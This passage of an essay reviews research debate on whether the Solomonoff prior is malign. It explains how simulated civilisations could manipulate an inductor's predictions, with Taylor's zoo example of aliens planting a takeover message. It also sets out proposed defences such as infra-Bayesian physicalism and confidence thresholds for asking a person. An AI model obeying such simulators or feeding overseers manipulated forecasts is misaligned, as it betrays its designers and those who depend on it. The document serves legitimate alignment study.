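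A cartesian agent may have no way to reason like a physicalist except through other reasoners, in which case it is making good use of what it has. But its designer could have avoided the waste by building a physicalist agent to begin with. Kosoy told AXRP that this would still have some advantages even if cartesian agents can discover physicalism for themselves. His view is close to Christiano's own advice to give a system the better prior from the start.

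The inner physicalist may also be dangerous. It could protect the outer agent from the simulators' argument, since it has no bridge rule to explain away, but Kosoy thought this might be "out of the frying pan and into the fire". The agent would now have a hypothesis with its own goal of being a likely hypothesis, which needn't match what the designers wanted. She expected two physicalists with identical goals to agree with each other, but inner physicalists in different cartesian agents would have different goals, because each would be trying to raise its own likelihood inside its host. As far as she knew, this could produce serious misalignment, but she had not worked out detailed examples.

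## Whether the agents inside a hypothesis can predict the inductor

In Kosoy's picture, the inductor predicts what distant agents will do. But the agents also have to predict the inductor, and their resources are limited too. To sway a decision in another universe, as the simulated agents in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* do, they have to find out:

- how the inductor weighs hypotheses, including which universal machine it uses
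- what data it has observed so far
- which of its predictions will affect an important decision
- which false prediction would lead to the decision they want.

The agents can know by reasoning alone, without calculating any probabilities, that a program keeps its weight as long as it matches the data. Predicting the data is harder, because nobody could work out every pixel of a camera's recording from general principles, and one wrong bit eliminates a program that prints definite bits.

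### Using a prior and understanding it

In 2024 nostalgebraist asked how agents in a computable universe could learn about the person using the Solomonoff prior, since the prior is uncomputable. If that person has a device that calculates uncomputable functions, the agents can't simulate the person's universe. If the person lives in a computable universe, they must be using an approximation of the prior. The agents can simulate that, but it isn't obvious that they can influence the approximation.

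An approximation that people would use in practice has to give an answer in reasonable time, so, like a speed prior, it probably gives almost no weight to short programs that run whole universes. According to nostalgebraist, the agents therefore can't influence the practical approximations they can reason about, and they can't reason about the Solomonoff prior well enough to use their influence over it.

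The malign-prior argument therefore works only if understanding and controlling a prior takes less power than using it. Nostalgebraist thought such a gap might be possible, but complained that the argument's defenders had never shown where it would come from.

The commenter with the ten experts replied that such gaps are common, since algorithms for the same problem can differ greatly in efficiency. Another participant objected that the other nine experts can also guess what the government trusts and where their rivals are weak. Predicting the outcome then requires thinking about all ten, unless one expert is much better than the rest and knows it.

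A third participant answered with a puzzle in which several people have to find the volume of a pyramid. One knows its height and some angles, another knows the areas of its faces, and everyone knows what type of measurements the others have. A good geometer can work out who can find the exact volume and who can only find upper and lower limits, without considering how anyone else thinks. This works only if all the players are perfect at geometry, because predicting their mistakes would require knowing details of their minds.

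The replies show that someone taking part in a search can know a great deal about how it will go without carrying it out, but not that the agents can get the data. The geometer knows which measurements the other players have but not the numbers themselves, which a malign hypothesis needs.

Nostalgebraist's point about speed is strongest against inductors that run their hypotheses. A commenter who ended up agreeing with Christiano observed that a simulated universe contributes nothing to an approximation that stops before the universe has produced any output. Only someone with dramatically more computing power would be affected. But not every reasoner favours fast programs. The commenter with the ten experts pointed to physics, where theories can take an enormous amount of computation to run. Physicists judge a theory by its simplicity and then look for ways to work out its consequences with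 less computation.

### A simulation that can't catch up with itself

Nostalgebraist also objected that if agents simulate an inductor that runs their own program, they must also simulate copies of that program and of themselves, who are simulating the inductor too. Each copy of the program runs more slowly than the one that contains it, because the program also computes the stars and galaxies in the agents' universe, which don't contribute to the simulation.

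Suppose the agents start the simulation at step *S* of their program, and the copy advances one step for every million steps of the original. The copy reaches its step *t* when the original reaches step

*S* + 1,000,000 · *t*,

which is always later than *t*. By the time the agents see which of their actions the inductor read off, they took that action long ago and can't change it.

The agents could try to reason ahead of the simulation. Nostalgebraist thought they could easily guess that the inductor will read a place again if it has read it once. Deciding what to write there would be much harder, because they would have to forecast another world's affairs over an extremely long time.

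This difficulty disappears if the inductor reasons about the agents without simulating them. One commenter pointed out that the agents can then simulate its reasoning quickly, because the reasoning doesn't contain a running copy of them. If the inductor's inference takes 10^12 steps and simulating each step takes 1,000 steps, the agents need 10^15 steps. A machine that performs 10^18 steps a second would finish in a millisecond. The two programs that copy each other's choices run forever because both simulate, but here only the agents do. Kosoy's reply to Christiano, that the inductor infers and doesn't simulate, therefore makes it easier for the agents to predict the inductor.

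### Approximations inside approximations

The commenter with the ten experts also defended the shortcut of treating the agents' approximation of the prior as exact for the purposes of theory, because competent agents would approximate it as well as they could.

Nostalgebraist doubted that small errors have small effects in this problem. Air has very little viscosity, but a calculation that sets it to zero misses the thin layer of slowed air next to an aircraft's wing and gets the forces on the wing wrong. Similarly, an approximate prior inside a program may contain programs that use a still coarser approximation, and so on. The result at the top level depends on the whole series, and nobody has worked out whether the series converges.

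The commenter replied that cruder models are often good enough at deeper levels. A chess program has to account for an opponent who is considering the program's own moves. Some programs model both players as moving at random beyond a certain depth, and they still play quite well. This is good evidence that mutual prediction can be useful without being exact. But a chess programmer can test a shortcut over thousands of games, while in Christiano's own account the agents never find out whether any of their attempts worked.

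The discussion then turned to reflective oracles. An agent who consulted one could ask what it was going to do and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids a contradiction by giving probabilities, such as 50% for each of two actions. A sceptic therefore suspected that agents trying to send a message through the prior would end up sending random noise. The commenter answered that if 2^100 actions are possible and only two are consistent with the oracle's answers, the agents have still conveyed 99 bits. The sceptic asked for a formal model, but nobody had one.

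### Aiming at an output that nobody can see

A critic of Christiano's original post questioned whether the agents can know what their own program prints. In the critic's model, a machine computes a universe on its work tapes and prints on an output tape that it never reads back. Nothing on the output tape can affect the inhabitants, so they can't observe which events the machine records. For every machine that prints 1 at some event, an equally simple one prints 0. The critic considered a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which may print 0, print 1 or do nothing. That gives 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty that the agents can't reduce by being more intelligent.

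Christiano replied that the agents don't need to know which machine they are in. Many machines compute the same universe and record different parts of it, and the agents only have to make some of them print the right sequence. Suppose the inductor has observed a string *x* and the agents want it to expect a 1 next. They send *x* followed by 1 as high-energy photons, with one frequency for 1 and another for 0. Some machines read the frequencies the wrong way round and print *x* with its 0s and 1s swapped. The inductor drops these because their output doesn't match its data. The machines that read the frequencies correctly print *x*, so the inductor keeps them, and they predict a 1 next.

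He added that an ordinary camera isn't easy for a machine to read either. He supposed, for illustration, that one output rule in 2^1000 reads a particular camera on Earth and one in 2^600 reads the highest-energy events in the universe. Agents who controlled those events would then have a 400-bit advantage over the honest hypothesis. They could also write the same data in many places at once.

This seems to me a good answer to the problem of the hidden output, but it works only if the agents know *x*.

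 The rest of the plan depends on how they could find it out.

### Sampling civilisations or estimating them

Another critic thought the agents wouldn't find the attempt worthwhile. They would have to simulate all kinds of universes, find the places where inductors guide important decisions, and perhaps simulate their own universe to learn where its output might come from. In return, they would gain only a small influence, shared with many rivals, and they might prefer to use their computers to simulate happy copies of themselves.

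Christiano answered that the agents can do the calculations once and write the results in many places. He also argued that competition among agents can't prevent them from manipulating the prior. If few agents manipulate it, each has a lot of influence, so others have a reason to join in. They stop joining only when the returns are low, and by then the manipulators have most of the weight. The critic accepted these answers.

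In a later exchange, Christiano described how a civilisation might obtain the data. With enough computing power, it could simulate universes it cares about, pick out the inductors that matter and sample the sequences they observe. He thought this was more likely to be intractable, in which case the civilisation would have to estimate the sequences in a scientific project lasting billions of years.

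Estimating is much less effective against an exact inductor. If the agents give the correct bit a probability of 99.9% every time, they lose about 0.00144 bits per observation, or 1,440 bits over a million observations. Even a 400-bit advantage in length doesn't make up for that loss if an honest program predicts every bit with certainty.

Christiano conceded part of this. He thought the agents would have the most trouble when an exact historical simulation predicts significantly better and takes a lot of computation. In those cases, the true Solomonoff prior might be benign after updating on real data. But he didn't think this would protect an agent that only *reasons* about Solomonoff induction, because such an agent can't tell whether a simulation is historically exact any better than the simulators can. He also noted that the simulation doesn't have to be feasible in small universes if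 the inhabitants of some very large ones can run it.

The critic who raised the hidden output made rough guesses, in bits, at the size of each of the agents' difficulties, and gave each guess a wide range.

| What the malign hypothesis needs | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 bits | 10–50 |
| The program hasn't started printing yet | 18 bits | 10–30 |
| The agents guess correctly how to control the output | 40 bits | 18–150 |
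| They decide to imitate the data of important inductors | 15 bits | 8–35 |
| They decide to deceive | 5 bits | 1–12 |
| Total | 96 bits | |

For comparison with this total, the critic guessed that an honest program that directly picks out data important to decision-makers would need 30 bits. On these figures, the honest program is 2^66 times as likely. The largest entry in the table is for the agents' guess about the output, which is a prediction problem.

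Christiano observed that the two entries about decisions come to 20 bits, which means only about one civilisation in a million tries. He found that surprisingly low but "not totally indefensible". He also thought the first three entries were too high, because a program could search many worlds for the easiest pattern to pick out among those a civilisation could build. He expected this to be simpler than searching for important inductors. The critic agreed that searching for such a pattern would save a lot of bits, and guessed that the two searches were within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

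Agents with far more weight than the honest hypothesis can act rarely and still control most of the prediction. If they have 1,000 times its weight, they control 99.9% of the prediction. If they toss a coin and act only on heads, they have 500 times its weight and still control 99.8%.

### Adversaria and Predictoria

Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* lists what it would take for Adversaria, the simulators' universe, to influence Predictoria, a universe where someone uses the Solomonoff prior. The simulators would run many simple universes from the viewpoint of important decision-makers and intervene just after the decisions. The table shows Wyeth's requirements and how each relates to prediction.

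| Demand | Bearing on prediction |
|---|---|
| Adversaria is simple to compute | None directly |
| Intelligent life evolves there, without being written into the program | None directly |
| It evolves fairly early, because very late times may take many bits to specify | Leaves less time for research on inductors |
| It cares a lot about influencing other universes | None directly |
| It has a lot of computing power | Decides whether it can simulate Predictoria or must estimate |
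| It may have to coordinate with similar universes | Each must reason about the others |
| Predictoria is computable, and preferably simple | Otherwise Adversaria needs far more simulations to include it |
| Predictoria can reason about Adversaria | The inductor must predict the agents |

Wyeth expects the last of these to be hard, and Predictoria's reasoning to be approximate. Several Adversarias may struggle to coordinate for a similar reason. No computable universe can calculate the Solomonoff prior, so none can fully work out how the others will respond to it.

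Wei Dai had argued that a simulated Predictoria could have about as much weight as the real one. Suppose both universes have the same laws. A program for the real Predictoria must specify those laws, Predictoria's starting conditions and where to read. A program for the simulation must specify the same laws, Adversaria's starting conditions and where the simulation runs. As in Xu's argument, whatever the inhabitants later plan or build adds nothing to the program's length. Dai added that Adversaria could stop each simulation some time after intervening and use the computers for a new one, based on a Predictoria that has seen no intervention. The simulations would then keep their weight relative to the real Predictoria over time.

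Wyeth replied that the hypothesis must also specify when the intervention happens. Fewer than 2^20 moments (about a million) can have descriptions shorter than 20 bits, which is at most about one in a million in a history of 10^12 moments. Moments that are easy to specify become rarer as the history grows, so Predictoria should eventually learn that it isn't in a simulation of this kind. But this could take many years, and Predictoria might still worry around important decisions.

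One commenter suggested that if Predictoria's descendants later became like Adversaria, they could look up what their ancestors had fed into the inductor instead of predicting it. That would remove the most demanding calculation, provided the records survived.

Another commenter doubted that Predictoria could infer anything about the simulators' values, because a multiverse contains simulators of every kind. Wyeth answered that if only one universe like Adversaria exists, a Solomonoff inductor will predict its values, and if there are several, their values may still have something in common. He concluded that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but that even if Adversaria met every requirement, it wouldn't drastically outweigh the alternatives at the start and would lose weight over time. He guessed that the Solomonoff prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

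### Granting inference to only one side

A critic who denies that the agents can reason about an inductor needs an argument that doesn't apply equally to the inductor's reasoning about the agents. The principle that nobody can know what a reasoner will do without running it would also rule out Kosoy's inductor, which reasons about agents it can't run. Programs that do the opposite of what someone predicts limit both sides equally, so the critic can't rely on them alone.

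The critic can consistently treat the two sides differently if they have different resources. An inductor with 10^12 steps can't simulate a distant civilisation, but the civilisation can easily simulate the inductor. If the inductor instead runs the agents as a hypothesis on a thousandth of its budget, the agents have too few steps to simulate the whole inductor as it works and have to rely on inference.

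The inductor and the agents may also need to predict each other with different precision. Kosoy's inductor needs only a rough idea of what simulators want, while agents who want to influence an exact Solomonoff inductor must predict its data almost bit for bit. Someone could therefore accept that both sides can reason about each other and still expect the agents to fail against the Solomonoff inductor. They would need a different argument for an inductor that only reasons about simulators, because it never compares the simulators' output with its data.

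Nostalgebraist argued that civilisations have a reason to manipulate an inductor that knows only averages only if they treat their choices as linked. But each civilisation is also trying to work out which universe it is in, so it could be manipulated too. If they all reason alike, they would be better off if nobody manipulated anyone, and an inductor that understood this could trust the prior.

A defender of the malign-prior argument largely agreed, but thought that some naive reasoners might still be worth attacking. Christiano had also said that the attack depends on whether the inductor can predict the agents. He wrote that the agents' project "doesn't get off the ground" unless their choices can influence what the inductor believes about them. This could happen if they committed early enough, or if their policy was predictable enough for the inductor's beliefs to track it.

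## What each picture implies for a bounded reasoner

Suppose an agent's designers make it ten times as efficient at everything it does. If malign hypotheses are dangerous because the agent runs reasoners better than itself, the change should make it safer. If they are dangerous because the agent can work out what distant simulators want, the change may make it easier to manipulate.

| | The inductor runs its hypotheses | The inductor infers what other agents would do |
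|---|---|---|
| When malign hypotheses matter | When a search finds a reasoner much better than the agent, and some important decisions give no feedback | When the agent knows enough metacosmology to guess what simulators want, and its prior favours simulations |
| Whether a more efficient reasoner is safer | Usually, because no hypothesis is far ahead of it | Not necessarily, because it also understands simulators better |
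| What would help | A better prior | Removing bridge rules, judging policies by their consequences, or not modelling distant minds |

### Efficiency and computing power

In the earlier example with a thousand hypotheses, the agent's own method took 10^13 steps and the best hypothesis, H, took 10^9. Deleting H didn't solve the problem, because the agent needed it. If the designers improve the agent's method until it takes 2 × 10^9 steps, the agent can delete H and answer the same questions in twice the time H took. H may still have aims of its own, but the agent no longer depends on it.

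A faster computer has a different effect, because an agent that uses the extra steps to search more widely may find hypotheses that are even further ahead of it. But a blind search can't get very far. A commenter on Xu's post calculated that a search using every atom in the universe until the end of time could test only about 2^800 programs. A machine that performs 10^18 steps a second and gives each program 10^9 steps could test every program of up to about 54 bits in a year. Xu guesses that the shortest program for a universe with agents in it is 128 bits. So if a real agent runs something smarter than itself, the agent probably found it through a more directed search, such as training a neural network.

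An agent that infers can become more obedient as it learns more. In the earlier example, an agent that considers ten kinds of simulators equally likely gains a reason to obey one kind if it learns that this kind makes up 30% of the total. Learning still more might reverse this, for example if the agent discovered that most civilisations never run the simulations they want others to believe in. So the danger needn't grow steadily with reasoning power, but there is no reason to expect it to shrink as it does for an agent that becomes as smart as the hypotheses it runs.

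### The 30-bit requirement

Under a confidence threshold, an agent acts on its own only if all the hypotheses above a certain share of the weight agree, and otherwise asks a person. The rule uses only weights and predictions, so it could protect an agent whether it gets those predictions by running its hypotheses or by inference. Kosoy thought the rule would become much more practical once hypotheses no longer needed bridge rules. Christiano replied that such methods don't work when malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999% of the probability, so the true hypothesis has to be within about 30 bits of them.

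The figure of 30 bits comes from a short calculation. If the malign hypotheses together lead the true one by *d* bits, they have 2^*d* times its weight, and the true hypothesis has a share of

1 / (1 + 2^*d*).

A malign share of 99.9999999% leaves 10^−9 for the true hypothesis, so 2^*d* is about 10^9 and the lead *d* is about 29.9 bits. A lead of 10 bits would leave the true hypothesis a share of about 0.1%, and the 100 bits in Kosoy's example would leave it about 8 × 10^−31. The malign hypotheses' weights also add up, so a thousand that each lead by 20 bits are as much of a problem as one that leads by 30.

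The designers could set a lower threshold, but the agent might then have to ask far more questions. Suppose the hypotheses make yes-or-no predictions, and the agent learns the right answer whenever it asks. Each question then eliminates at least one hypothesis whose share is above the threshold *τ*, so the share of the true hypothesis grows by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *τ*). No share can exceed 1, so if the true hypothesis started with share *w*, the agent asks at most about ln(1/*w*)/*τ* questions. For the 628-bit ordinary hypothesis in the earlier table, the limit is about 43,000 questions at a threshold of 1%, and about 435 billion at a threshold of 10^−9, though the agent may need far fewer.

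All this assumes that the true hypothesis is on the agent's list. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the idealised agent AIXI can't consider a world that contains a second AIXI, because no program on its list can compute such a world. A bounded agent's list doesn't contain the true world either, so the 30 bits have to measure the distance to the best honest approximation.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

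Kosoy and Appel's proposal for closing the gap is infra-Bayesian physicalism, which removes bridge rules. Kosoy explained the idea to AXRP roughly as follows:

1. A hypothesis describes the universe from a bird's-eye view. It covers the possible physical states, the possible outputs of programs, and how the two are connected.
2. The agent knows its own program, which takes a history of observations and returns an action.
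3. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent makes two suppositions. In one, its program responds to a red room by raising the left hand. In the other, it raises the right.
4. If the physical universe would look different in the two cases, the universe is running the program on that input. The hypothesis therefore predicts that the agent will see a red room.
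5. The agent compares such predictions with what it has seen. It chooses the policy with the lowest expected loss, assuming the worst about anything its hypotheses leave open.

The test in steps 3 and 4 has a mathematical form that Kosoy and Appel call the bridge transform. Suppose a program answers 0 or 1, and the only physical fact is whether a lamp is on. If the lamp is on exactly when the answer is 1, the universe runs the program. If the lamp is always on, there is no evidence that the program is running. If the lamp is on 90% of the time when the answer is 1 and 10% of the time when it is 0, the two distributions overlap by 20%, and the program runs with a probability of at least 80%.

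The same test works in every universe, so a hypothesis doesn't have to use bits to specify where the agent's camera is or how particles make up its pixels. In the earlier table, the ordinary hypothesis drops from 628 bits to 400, while the simulation hypothesis stays at 528. The ordinary hypothesis now needs 128 fewer bits than the simulation hypothesis, where before it needed 100 more. Simulators who run the agent's program on the same inputs still pass the test, and Kosoy accepts that malign hypotheses don't disappear, but claims that they lose their astronomical advantage.

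The number of copies doesn't matter to a physicalist agent either. Kosoy argues that nobody can say where one copy ends and the next begins. Two servers in different rooms may look like two copies, but it is unclear whether one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors counts as one copy or two. If copies don't count, a superintelligence gains nothing by simulating an AI a million times instead of once. This would remove the 20-bit advantage in Arbital's version of the attack, which doesn't depend on bridge rules.

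Kosoy's conjecture that physicalist agents in the same universe would come to agree has not been proved. Even if it is true, it would only rule out lasting disagreement between an AI and a user who both reason this way, and they could still agree on something false.

The approach puts unusual limits on what an agent can value. An agent that valued physical objects such as diamonds would need a rule for recognising them in terms of particles. According to *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, this would be another bridge rule, and simulators could exploit it by making their own universe's "diamonds" easier to recognise. A physicalist agent therefore cares only about which programs are running and what they output, so a simulated diamond is as good as a real one.

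In the original version, the agent also can't prefer that a program not run. It can never be certain that a program isn't running, because a more detailed description of the universe might show that it is. Since the agent plans for the worst case, such a preference would have no effect on its choices. Kosoy and Appel therefore require that running more programs never makes things worse for the agent, which they call the monotonicity principle. This principle makes the destruction of the universe the worst possible outcome, although people can imagine worse ones. Kosoy has called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives new definitions that remove the requirement.

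A bounded agent can't use the theory as it stands. Kosoy said on the AXRP podcast that the amount of computation depends on the prior, and that a bounded version of the Solomonoff prior would be computable but need a great deal of computation. She and Appel had not yet proved that their agents learn faster than cartesian ones. The commenter who doubted metacosmology also doubted that programmers would have such fine control over an advanced AI's hypotheses. Kosoy answered that programmers do control the hypotheses, because the specific code they write works well for some and not for others.

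Other researchers have tried more directly to make AIXI part of its world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies joint AIXI, a variant that must also predict its own actions. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that such an agent would fail. The paper has both positive and negative results.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism mainly helps agents that infer. It also removes the bridge-rule advantage of hypotheses that an inductor runs, but a hypothesis that is ahead because it reasons better would stay ahead.

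### Simulation warfare

Christiano agreed that removing bridge rules takes away one advantage of malign hypotheses, but he didn't think it solved the problem. He expected malign hypotheses to gain a lot from what he called the influence update, which closely resembles Xu's anthropic update. On Xu's guesses, it is worth about 30 to 40 bits. In the table, this would still leave the ordinary world about 90 bits ahead, but most of the table's numbers are invented.

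An inductor that located itself in the world might make the same update and so match this advantage. Taylor, in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, found that such an inductor would then face "simulation warfare". In her example, a person in a sealed room is going to think for a year and then type a message. People don't want to wait, so they give an inductor the data so far and ask it to predict the message. Alien civilisations guess these data and build their own inductors. They give each one the same data, followed by a message that would let the aliens take over the humans' system if the humans' inductor predicted it.

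Suppose the aliens build 999 such inductors for every natural one. If an inductor considers itself equally likely to be any inductor with its data, it gives the aliens' message a probability of 99.9%. It hasn't made a mistake in reasoning, because most inductors in its position do receive that message.

The inductor might try to ignore simulations. But the aliens could use real planets, which Taylor calls zoos, and influence the person in the room with tiny robots. The inductor could instead give more weight to planets with more influence over the universe. If Earth counts a million times as much as a zoo, 999 zoos reduce Earth's share only to 99.9%. But the designers have to know beforehand which parts of the universe are important. If their measure overrates some worthless region, the aliens can give zoos access to it. If each zoo then counts as much as Earth, the natural inductor's share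 is 0.1% again. Taylor was pessimistic about finding the right measure before having a working inductor, and reports that Christiano was too.

She didn't expect a penalty on running time to help, because a hypothesis can reason abstractly about the chance that Earth is in a zoo with little computation. A commenter asked whether the abstract reasoner would still have to simulate the aliens to know what to read from the zoos. This is a good objection to Taylor's example, where the inductor has to predict the exact message, but a weaker one for an agent that needs only a rough idea of what the aliens want.

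A severe enough penalty may still help inductors that run their hypotheses. Taylor reports Christiano's view that neural networks are probably benign if they never reuse a weight. Each step of computation in such a network needs its own parameters, so a billion steps need at least roughly a billion parameters. A network that reuses its weights can run a long computation, such as the Game of Life, with very few parameters.

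A physicalist agent would conclude that the universe runs its program both on Earth and in the zoos. It doesn't count copies, so it wouldn't conclude that it is 999 times as likely to be in a zoo as on Earth. It would have to find the policy that does best in all those places together.

### Judging policies by their consequences

Christiano thought that ruling out malign hypotheses would probably require a decision-theoretic approach. In this approach, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. It uses induction only to learn how its decisions are connected to the things it values, and it gives its own experiences no special weight.

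An agent that can't tell Earth from the zoos has to choose one policy for all of them. Suppose ignoring the aliens gains a million units of value on Earth and loses 1 unit in each of the 999 zoos, while obeying them does the reverse. Ignoring them gains 999,001 units overall, so the agent ignores them even if it is 99.9% sure that its next observation will come from a zoo. A commenter on Taylor's post similarly argued that a consequentialist agent with the right utility function doesn't need a separate measure of importance.

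Kosoy replied to Christiano that infra-Bayesian physicalism "sort of does that", because it evaluates whole policies without first updating on the agent's observations. She described it as a formal version of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses in advance how to respond to every possible observation. Christiano wasn't sure how her agent differed from the one he had in mind.

The approach doesn't stop an agent from obeying simulators who could really give it something it wants. Kosoy observed that the attack resembles acausal bargaining, in which agents with no contact make deals by reasoning about one another. She thought decision theories that block this bargaining might block the attack too.

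The harder problem is getting the right utility function. An agent could learn what to value by watching a person, but it would then depend on predictions about that person, and malign hypotheses could make those predictions wrong. Christiano thought this would leave the agent open to attack with or without bridge rules.

A commenter on Taylor's post suggested a two-part defence. Designers would let hypotheses refer to the agent's own code for very few bits, which brings the true hypothesis close in weight to the malign ones. They would also give little importance to times for which the hypotheses disagree about what the person will do. Attackers have to predict correctly for a long time before they deceive, so the agent can still learn what the person wants over that period. For example, it might learn to keep a hospital supplied with power this year without learning what the person wants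 for the next century. Another participant thought this was a decent approach for designers who are content with such intermediate goals and plan to use the system to build a better one.

Judging policies by their consequences is most useful for an agent that infers, because it can accept what its metacosmology implies without obeying the simulators. It could also help an agent that runs its hypotheses, as long as no malign hypothesis supplies its predictions of what each policy would do. But it doesn't help a system that only makes forecasts, because such a system chooses no policies. Kosoy told AXRP that simulators could still attack such a system by making it give a forecast that leads people to do something irreversible.

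### Starting with a better prior

Christiano's preferred remedy, a better prior from the start, works for forecasting systems too. A short calculation gives how much better the prior would have to be. A prior P is universal if, for every computable prior Q, there is some constant *c* above zero such that

P(*x*) > *c* · Q(*x*) for every string *x*.

A crude universal prior can therefore give weight to the real world directly, through a program that describes the world, or indirectly, through a program that describes a reasoner with a better prior. Suppose the data have a probability of 2^−*a* by the direct route and 2^−*b* under the reasoner's prior, and describing the reasoner takes *r* bits. The indirect route then leads by

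*a* − *b* − *r* bits.

If *a* is 600, *b* is 450 and *r* is 100, the reasoner leads by 50 bits, more than Christiano's threshold allows. If the designers give the system the reasoner's prior, the direct route's probability becomes 2^−450, and the reasoner is 100 bits behind. The two priors don't have to match exactly. Improving the system's prior by 20 bits would bring the true hypothesis within 30 bits of the malign one.

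Christiano thinks it would be hard to control the reasoner while keeping the crude prior, because a system tends to move towards any better method it can find. His remedy assumes that people can work out the better prior before a search finds a reasoner that uses it.

A better prior is most useful for an inductor that runs its hypotheses, since it removes the reason for predicting through another reasoner. It may do less for an agent that infers, because the better prior might still give simulations a high probability. Christiano thought that most people like us are in simulations by a simple count, but that this was unclear under a more realistic weighting. One commenter expected weighting by simplicity to give the same result as counting. If so, an agent could have the best possible prior and still have to decide what to do about its simulators.

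### Not modelling distant minds

Arbital's advice to keep an AI from thinking about distant superintelligences can help only an agent that infers. If an agent runs its hypotheses, its search may find a program that contains a reasoner even if the agent has no beliefs about distant minds.

As Kosoy objected, an agent won't stay ignorant of metacosmology as it becomes more capable. By then a mistake would probably do more harm.

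The commenter who doubted metacosmology proposed an aversion instead. The AI would learn to recognise when it was rebuilding its whole picture of the world from arguments about who it is, and would dislike doing so. If such reasoning also seemed useful for something, the AI would stop and ask. The commenter thought this might be good enough for a superhuman AI that helps people build later systems, though perhaps not for a superintelligence. Kosoy could imagine training an AI against this kind of thinking, but said it was "not trivial". An aversion could last longer than ignorance, since it need not disappear as the AI learns more. But the AI would have to recognise the forbidden reasoning before accepting it, even in forms its designers never thought of.
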